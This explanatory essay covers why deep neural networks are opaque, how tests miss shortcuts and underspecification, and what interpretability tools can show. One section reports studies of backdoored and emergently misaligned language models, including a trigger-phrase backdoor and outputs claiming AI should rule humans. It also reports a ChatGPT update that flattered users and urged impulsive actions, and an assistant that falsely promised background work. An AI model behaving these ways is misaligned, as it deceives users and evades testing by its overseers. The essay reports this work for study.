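# The opacity of deep neural networks and the risk of adopting results that nobody can explain

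## What does it mean to call a deep neural network opaque?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an X-ray image, into an output, such as a diagnosis, through a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers write the framework for those steps, but most of the numbers in them come from training on examples. People use these networks to read medical scans, monitor earthquakes and run chatbots. The networks often work well, but often nobody, including their developers, can say which properties of the input led to a given output. Writers on artificial intelligence call a system opaque when even a person with full access to it cannot say why it gives the outputs it does.

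Opacity matters most to people who act on a network's outputs. Hospital staff who follow a network's advice and see their patients recover will probably form a belief about why the advice worked, and that belief may be wrong. Psychologists and organisation theorists use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where a lesson feels compelling but the believed link between action and outcome is false. The risk of such learning from opaque networks depends partly on what is hidden and from whom.

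### Layers, weights and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, usually with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and 1, and no constant, the sum is 4 and the unit returns 4. If the second weight is −1 instead, the sum is −2 and the unit returns 0. The number a unit returns is called its activation.

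The units are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. A network is deep when it has more than one layer between input and output. Large language models have tens or hundreds of billions of weights.

Nobody sets those weights by hand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Developers choose the architecture, which is the number and arrangement of the units, and a computer draws the initial weights at random. The training algorithm then runs the network on examples with known answers and measures the error with a formula, the loss function. For every weight it works out the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that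 weight rose, and moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

A toy network that only multiplies its input by a single weight of 0.5 returns 1 for the input 2. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is the squared difference, the loss is 4 and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises the weight to 1.3, which changes the output to 2.6 and reduces the loss to 0.16. Training a real network repeats this kind of correction many times, adjusting all the weights at once. Developers then try the network on a test set, examples that they kept out of training, and put it to use if the error is low enough. Nobody writes a rule such as "a dark patch here means a tumour" at any point in this process, so whatever rule the network follows is contained in the final weights.

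### Readable weights, unreadable reasons

Anyone who has the file can print every weight and, for any input, every activation, but even an expert cannot tell from the printout why the network labelled a particular scan as cancer. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this paradox as a gap between structure, which is transparent, and inner workings, which "elude understanding", and traces it to features. A feature is a property of the input that a network responds to, and an internal feature is the pattern of activations that represents such a property in the network. A programmer who writes a diagnostic program by hand names a variable "tumour diameter" and knows what it stands for. A unit in a network has only a position and a list of weights, and its activation may mix several properties, because a layer can store more internal features than it has dimensions (superposition).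 General theory helps with general questions, such as why networks tend to do better with more data, but it does not explain why a network made a particular diagnosis.

Physicists have long faced the problem that a complete record of a system may not explain it. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape". Nobody could find turbulence or temperature in it, because those terms belong to a coarser description than the one on the tape. Someone who reads a network's weights is in much the same position, except that a coarser description already exists for water.

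### Opaque to whom?

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), distinguished three kinds of opacity. A bank may keep its credit model secret. If it published the model, most customers would lack the expertise to read it. Even an expert with access to the model may fail to understand it, because optimisation over thousands of dimensions does not proceed in steps that match human reasoning. Disclosure can address the first kind and education the second, but neither does much about the third, which is why deep networks are a special worry. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, similarly distinguishes shallow opacity, where the bank could find out why it refused a customer but does not tell them, from standard opacity, where the bank's own analysts do not know either.

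The philosophical term is older than today's networks. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces it to Humphreys's work on computer simulations. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, roughly the elements that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the process, and unless it is essential, it can disappear as that person learns more. Müller reports that Juan Durán and Nico Formanek later narrowed the definition to the steps of the justification that a person can neither access nor survey.

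Deep neural networks add a further kind of opacity to that of simulations. A climate scientist cannot follow every step of a simulation but did choose the equations, and knows that one variable means air pressure. With deep networks, modelling choices that scientists used to make happen during training. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses Humphreys's later term for deep networks, representational opacity, which covers both how a network builds its model of the data and what the parts of that model stand for.

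### Søgaard's argument from size and training order

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which properties of networks make them opaque, whereas most writers on the subject assume the opacity and ask what follows from it. He starts by defining two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from the training data. The same distinction applies to a doctor, who can explain a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or by saying that the symptoms match those of her earlier cancer patients.

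He takes a model that everyone finds transparent, adds one property, and sees whether the model turns opaque. He uses small decision trees, which are nested if-then questions, and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A Naive Bayes classifier for film reviews records how likely each word is to appear in a positive and in a negative review, and combines those probabilities to classify a review as one or the other.

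| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values on a continuous scale, not discrete symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Output need not change in proportion to input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Hidden units without a meaning fixed in advance | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training in small batches, with results that depend on their order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

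Size can make a classifier opaque because human memory is limited. A short review may contain four positive words and two negative ones, and anyone can see that four outweigh two. In a long enough review, the tally has more entries than a reader can remember, although each entry is as simple as before. The classifier is still training-transparent at any size, because each probability is a plain statistic of the whole data set that anyone can recompute.

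Incrementality gives the opposite result. Søgaard argues that even a network with two weights is training-opaque, because thousands of examples pushed each weight back and forth in an order that developers seldom record. But training history doesn't affect inference-opacity. A random draw of initial weights could, by luck, exactly match the final weights of a trained network, and the two networks would be equally hard to read even though one had never been trained.

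He uses familiar examples to argue that continuous values, nonlinearity and hidden units don't make a network opaque either. Naive Bayes also works with continuous values. A tax that starts above a threshold is nonlinear, and people cope with it. He compares hidden units to mass, which physicists treat as a single quantity although it is the product of volume and density, and which nobody finds mysterious.

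Søgaard's argument that instrumentality is not a source of opacity is the least convincing. Adding one property to a small model cannot show whether that property causes opacity in large ones, and instrumentality seems to cause it only there. A reader can still look up "dreadful" in a Naive Bayes classifier with a million entries and know what the entry means, whereas a single weight in an equally large network means nothing by itself. To the objection that the properties might act together, Søgaard replies that not every network has all five, and that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque, however it was built. He presents the claim that size is the only source of opacity as a bold hypothesis and admits that he has no proof. Even if the hypothesis is true, two models of the same size could still differ a good deal in how opaque they are.

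His conclusion is also narrower than some of the claims it is used to support. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) cites him for the claim that any system based on neural networks is opaque in practice and in principle, but on his account a tiny network is opaque only in its training.

### Does a full record of training remove the opacity?

Stein and Raidl analyze the opacity of training with tools from the study of complex systems such as weather and animal populations. Their term "learning opacity" is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity. It covers any failure to understand how the weights evolve, including how fast training settles and what sort of solution it reaches. They find three sources. First, training is sensitive to the method for drawing the initial weights. In one experiment they cite, a network trained successfully with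 one method but never settled with another, though the methods differed in a single parameter. Second, training involves feedback, because the correction to each weight depends on the current values of all the others and in turn affects later corrections to them. Third, training is sensitive to the data and their order. In a study by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, an imperceptible change to one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

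Dependence on the order of the data is what Søgaard calls incrementality. For Søgaard, what led a network to its weights is inaccessible only if the training history is missing. Stein and Raidl disagree, because their researchers already have the algorithm, settings, data and code, and still cannot foresee even the rough course of a run. Nonlinearity also matters here. A one-line formula from population biology, next value = 4 × current value × (1 − current value), gives about 0.53 after ten steps if it starts at 0.51, and about 0.996 if it starts at 0.52. Even with only one variable, nobody could guess the outcome without doing the arithmetic.

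That is a fair reason to doubt that the order of the data explains all of training-opacity. It gives weaker support to Stein and Raidl's further suggestion that some opacity may be irreducible, because most of their evidence concerns prediction before the run. People may still be able to explain a process afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it.

Müller goes furthest in calling opacity permanent, but his term "deep opacity" concerns what a body of data might reveal. An analyst can know what today's methods extract from a data set, but not what later methods will extract or what combining it with another set will reveal. Organisations have released databases that they believed were anonymous, and outsiders then found ways to identify the people in them. This undermines informed consent, which is Müller's concern. The same problem would arise with an ordinary table of hospital records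 and no neural network, so it neither supports nor refutes Søgaard's account. Müller also describes a partial remedy, differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to the answers a database gives and guarantees that no method can work back from them to an individual's data.

### Compared with people

Some writers think human minds are more opaque than deep neural networks. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnea patients have all, by coincidence, had bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses sleep apnea in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, and he suspects that they swayed her. (In a network, such a misleading cue would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.) Nobody can check whether Eric is right, because Mary may be unaware of the bias, she may not remember the earlier patients, and no scanner can read the computation out of her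 brain. With a network, investigators can print out the whole computation and, if the developers kept the training history, consult that too.

*On the Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* (Thomson, van Stein and colleagues, 2023) adds evidence from cognitive science. People rationalise their decisions after the fact. Their think-aloud reports are incomplete, and recordings of their brain activity give a fragmentary picture that shifts with context. Researchers also know less about how activity evolves in a brain than in an artificial network. An experimenter can rerun a network with one pixel changed and everything else identical. Nobody can do that with Mary, or with a ministry or a large company, where a decision passes through many people, some of whom have since left.

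Networks clearly offer better access than people do, but it is less clear that they better provide what people want from an explanation. Müller points out that someone who asks why they were refused a credit card wants a justification they can weigh and dispute more than a causal history. Mary can give one by citing Eric's shallow breathing, and a colleague can check whether that warrants the diagnosis, regardless of what went on in her head. Müller also notes that John Zerilli and colleagues accuse critics of holding machines to a double standard, and he grants that human abilities in this regard are not too impressive. Whether anyone needs an explanation before relying on a result is a separate question.

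### From a printout to an explanation

If the trouble with a network is too much information, an explanation has to leave most of it out. The most common methods produce attributions, scores that say how much an input or a component contributed to an output. LIME, one of the best known, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the scores. SHAP, another popular method, averages the difference between the predictions with and without a feature. Thomson and colleagues point out that chance in the sampling can change the scores, that LIME may try inputs that could never occur, and that both methods handle features that act jointly rather badly. The result can be what they call a false explanation, one that is inaccurate or misleading.

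A faithful explanation, by contrast, describes what the system in fact computed, as opposed to one that merely sounds right. Søgaard compares the difficulty to a summary of *The Lord of the Rings*: half a page has to leave out more than a full page does. He states it as a quantity to minimise,

mismatch with the original network + λ × number of parameters in the explanation

where λ expresses how much a person values brevity over accuracy. Current methods sit awkwardly on this scale. Researchers can prune away 19 of every 20 weights in some networks with little loss of performance, but a network of a million weights then still has 50,000, far too many to take in. Saliency maps, which give each pixel of an image one score, are easy to take in, and the studies that Søgaard cites found them unreliable.

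## Why can tests fail to show what a network has learned?

Developers can measure how often a network is right without reading its weights, by running it on a held-out test set and counting the errors. But they usually make the training and test sets by collecting one large set of examples and splitting it at random. If an irrelevant detail correlates with the right answer in the large set, it will do so in both parts, and a network that relies on the detail will pass the test.

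A network can pass a test by using a shortcut, a detail that happens to go with the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to sort them by position. Sorting by shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test with the same layout cannot distinguish these three rules. The network's design also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, could not have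 taken this shortcut.

Animals can also pass a test without learning what it was meant to measure. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that found their way through a maze by the smell of its paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, although rats have very crude colour vision.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect a disease on scans. Half of its patients have the disease, and two features on the scans predict the diagnosis. One is a sign of the disease itself, such as a shadow on the lung, which matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases at any hospital. The other is a printed marker with no medical meaning, perhaps from a scanner that staff mostly use for very ill patients. At this hospital, the marker matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases in both the training and test sets.

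On 1,000 test scans, a network that follows the disease sign gets 900 right and a network that follows the marker gets 950. Developers who choose by score will pick the one that follows the marker. Training also pushes a network toward the marker, because the marker matches the correct answer in 95% of the training scans too.

A network that uses both features has the same problem. If the two features' errors are independent, the features will give different answers on 140 of the 1,000 scans. The marker will be right on 95 of those and the disease sign on 45. The network will therefore be most accurate if it follows the marker whenever the two differ, which gives the same answers as using the marker alone.

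Now suppose a new hospital buys the network. Half of the patients there are sick as well, but the marker has nothing to do with who is sick. Call the share of scans that carry the marker *m*. The network is right about sick patients whose scans have the marker and healthy patients whose scans don't:

accuracy = ½ × m + ½ × (1 − m) = ½

The result is 50% for any value of *m*. The network now does no better than random guessing, while the network with the lower test score would still have been right 90% of the time. The first hospital made no error in its testing. The 95% figure was a correct estimate of how the network would do on more scans from that hospital, and a test set ten times as large would only have confirmed it.

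If the marker matched the diagnosis in 90% of cases instead of 95%, both networks would get 900 scans right, and the test would give no reason to prefer either. Which rule a network learned could then depend on its random initial weights. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many different learned rules fit the training and test data equally well.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the two cases lead to different predictions. If the data favour the marker, networks trained in the same way should all fail at the new hospital. If the scores tie, some will fail and others won't, and the developers can't know which kind of network they have until they test it on something new.

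### Horses and aeroplanes

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known shortcut in image recognition. The study examined two programs trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both programs recognised horses very well on the test set. The researchers computed a saliency map, or heatmap, for each photograph, and one program's heatmaps mostly highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, a line of text often described as a copyright notice, and nobody had noticed it. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the program's score for "horse". When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the program's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

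The program that read the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier. The deep neural network in the same study relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. But it had learned to treat plain blue borders as evidence of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square images, so software filled out the borders of the photographs, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found it only when a program grouped the heatmaps by similarity.

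Both programs in the horse story scored well, yet each had a flaw that nobody suspected. The story shows how little the test score revealed about shortcuts, but not that deep networks are especially prone to them.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

The hospital marker in the worked example has close counterparts in medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept a third set from Indiana University for an outside test. The three sets contained 158,323 X-rays. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the others.

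The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The figure of 0.931 was too high because pooling the hospitals had made the task easier. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, both lower than its score in Indiana, so the drop does not show a loss of skill at the new hospital. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, which made the hospital a strong clue to the diagnosis. Ranking the test images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

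Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was wrong on 12 of 22,062 images from NIH and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so removing the token would not have solved the problem.

They then tested whether networks use this information. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on held-out images rose to 0.899 and the score on Indiana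 images was 0.641. The rise is solid evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana set had only 39 images with pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

Training a network for a single hospital doesn't guarantee safety either. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and one network could tell the two departments' images apart without error. The wards also had more pneumonia. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in equipment only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

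### COVID-19 and the limits of outside tests

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks from similar data. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. A network could therefore label every image correctly by detecting any consistent difference between the two sources.

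The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of that performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues expected training on the Spanish images to work better, since the positives and negatives there came from one region. It didn't, possibly because the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times.

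To see what the networks relied on, the researchers edited the images. X-rays carry a small letter that marks the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the letters between one positive and one negative X-ray, the odds of COVID-19 that the network gave the negative patient rose about a millionfold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

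The study also weakens the usual advice to test at another hospital, because such a test won't reveal a shortcut that works at both. Networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at new hospitals too, so if more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could improve its score without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. Zech and colleagues give another example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to recognise the tube. That would work in almost any hospital's archive but be useless in an emergency room, where the patients who need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

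Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each search for one known kind of shortcut. Tests with these networks showed that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as chest tubes, which a contrast detector would miss. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models, and warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. It presents software to screen X-ray collections for problems before anyone trains a network on them.

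### A feature nobody could find

In these cases the researchers eventually learned what the shortcut was, but Judy Gichoya and colleagues could not explain their result in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. On chest X-rays the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists see nothing in such images that indicates a patient's race.

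The team tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. The team also filtered the images, removing fine detail in one test and everything except fine detail in another. The networks still predicted race well, even from some images so degraded that a person could not recognise them as X-rays.

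The finding shows that information about race is available to networks trained to detect disease, not that they use it. If race and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, a network could use race as a shortcut without anyone seeing it in the image. William Lotter (2024) later explained part of how the networks predict race. Technical settings for taking and processing the X-rays influenced their predictions, and this influence partly reflected differences in how the original hospitals had imaged their patients.

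### Fifty networks with the same score

Underspecification is harder to demonstrate than a shortcut because it requires comparing more than one network. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They checked that the resulting networks did equally well on the held-out test, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

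For ordinary photographs, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The stress tests included heavily distorted versions of the same photographs and ObjectNet, a set of pictures of everyday objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
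| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks had nearly identical scores on ordinary photographs. Their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones, and a network's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the distorted ones. Networks with similar overall accuracy can also disagree about many individual pictures. Two of these networks gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and for 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet.

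Medical studies offer weaker evidence of the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera absent from training. The copies differed more on that camera than on the standard test, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions also varied in their accuracy on particular skin types. Chance would not easily explain the variation for one skin type, but it could for another where the variation had looked just as suspicious. D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory.

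Researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models matched human judgments about equally well, but some associated occupations with men or women much more strongly than others did. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that trained one such model and checked only its accuracy would not know where in that range its model fell.

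The same problem can arise in much simpler models. D'Amour and colleagues also use a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from the case numbers. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.6 and D is 2.5. Both versions fit the early data equally well, yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 6% in the second.

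Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious (D). This is much less practical for a deep network, because nobody knows which of its millions of weights corresponds to D. Developers can instead decide what behaviour they need and test for it directly, which works as long as they think of the right test.

### A hole in a champion's game

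Even Go programs that have learned from millions of games against themselves and are far stronger than any human can have hidden flaws. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for a weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games.

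The attacking program won without playing Go well. It encouraged KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's own groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo reacted too late to save its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat a KataGo program without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs, which suggests that they share a defect and that the result was not just bad luck in one training run.

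The programs' strong results against ordinary opponents had not revealed the flaw, presumably because good players seldom steer a game into such positions. Somebody found it only by searching for it with a program built for the purpose. This matters for anyone who treats these programs' moves as lessons in good play.

KataGo's developers added positions of this type to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this repair, along with repeated rounds of training new attackers and defenders against each other, and a different network architecture. Some of the repairs stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. The programs had apparently learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea, which is much the same failure as learning a shortcut.

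### Language models and behaviour nobody tested for

A chatbot can go wrong in many more ways than a network that only checks scans for pneumonia. Developers usually train a language model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. Afterwards, they can check only for problems they have thought of, and two studies from 2025 show that training can cause problems that seem unrelated to what the model was trained on.

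Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class, so the code alone was not the cause.

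In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model misbehaved broadly when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

Checking the training data may not reveal what a network has learned either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy said "owl" 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies could spread between models in the same way.

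The effect largely vanished when the two models had different origins, so the numbers evidently don't contain a message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two networks start from the same weights and one is trained to imitate the other's outputs on any subject, a small enough training step can't move it further from the other network and will generally move it closer. A model that learns to imitate the other's numbers therefore also picks up some of its other traits.

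Both studies involved models that researchers had altered on purpose, but OpenAI has described a case in its product ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

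OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic update got past the company's checks. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations for release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no number to support their impression. The company released the update on the basis of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

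The trial with users was a particularly weak check. Among other changes, the update rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this probably made the problem worse, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The trial asked other users whether they liked the result, so it had the same bias. It could not show whether the model had learned to give good advice or only to win approval, just as a test set from the same hospital could not show whether the network in the worked example had learned the disease sign or only the marker.

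### What developers found after release in 2026

A year later, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

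The cause was an optional "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. In training, OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the personality's playful style. When staff compared answers to the same problems, the signal tended to score those with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the data sets they checked. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's own outputs as training examples. By the time staff found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its coding version needed an instruction to avoid mentioning the creatures.

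Mentions of goblins do little harm and are easy to count, but explaining them still took months. A slight bias in medical or financial advice would be harder to find because there would be no single word to search for.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a way to look for problems without knowing in advance what they are. OpenAI used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, for those in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the company's rules for model behaviour. In one, the assistant promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and left the user waiting for hours. In another, it ended eight messages in a row with the same question, though each message would have looked fine in an ordinary test.

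The method starts from users who become unhappy, so it can miss problems that please users. The sycophantic update of 2025 got through because users were pleased. The judges are also language models, so the method can miss problems that they fail to detect. Sheahan reports that newer models agree better with human experts about how serious a problem is, but that comparison covers only problems that the experts could recognise.

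## Why does looking inside a network not settle what it has learned?

Someone who cannot think of the right test can still look inside the network. Researchers have built many tools for this, and some have led to discoveries, such as the source tag on the horse photographs. But networks store features in a way that makes them hard to find, and several popular tools produce convincing results even for networks that have learned nothing.

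### Five features in two dimensions

A network would be easy to inspect if each unit responded to just one feature, such as dog snouts or the colour red. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some units in image networks do this, but that such units seem rare in large language models. It explains the difference by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

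A layer with two units has two dimensions, so anyone can plot its activations as a point on a sheet of paper. A feature is a direction on the paper, and the layer records the feature by moving the point in that direction. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

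Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72° apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. If a single feature is present at strength 1, the readings are:

- 1 for the feature itself
- cos 72° = 0.309 for each of its two neighbours
- cos 144° = −0.809 for each of the other two

A threshold removes the false readings. If each unit in the next layer subtracts 0.309 and returns zero when the result is not positive, only the real feature produces a nonzero output, 0.691.

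If the arrows are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, feature 2 lies between features 1 and 3. When features 1 and 3 are present together, feature 2 receives 0.309 from each, so it reads 0.618, well above the threshold. Features 1 and 3 partly cancel each other, so each reads only 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, below the threshold. The network therefore detects feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3, which are present. No better method of reading the point would fix this, because feature 2 alone, at strength 0.618, produces exactly the same point.

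Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. If each of the five is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 8% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, that figure rises to 81%. Many real features are rare. Most sentences, for example, have nothing to do with DNA or contract law. Large layers also have room for far more features than a sheet of paper, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

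As a result, single units no longer have a single meaning. If arrow 1 points along the first unit's axis, that unit's activation is 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and −0.809 for features 3 and 4. An activation of 0.309 could mean feature 2, feature 5 or a weakly present feature 1. The inputs that excite this unit will therefore be a mixture with no common theme. Rotating the pentagon doesn't help, because five arrows cannot all lie along two axes.

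Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. They also point out that a network may use features that people have no concept for. If AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has discovered a useful chemical structure, biologists might not recognise it even if someone showed them the direction that represents it.

### Scores for the inputs

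Attribution methods score the parts of the input rather than examining the hidden units. The simplest reuses the slope calculation from training, but applies it to pixels instead of weights. For each pixel, it calculates how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Colouring the image by these slopes, or gradients, gives a saliency map. One variant, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. Another multiplies each slope by the pixel's value.

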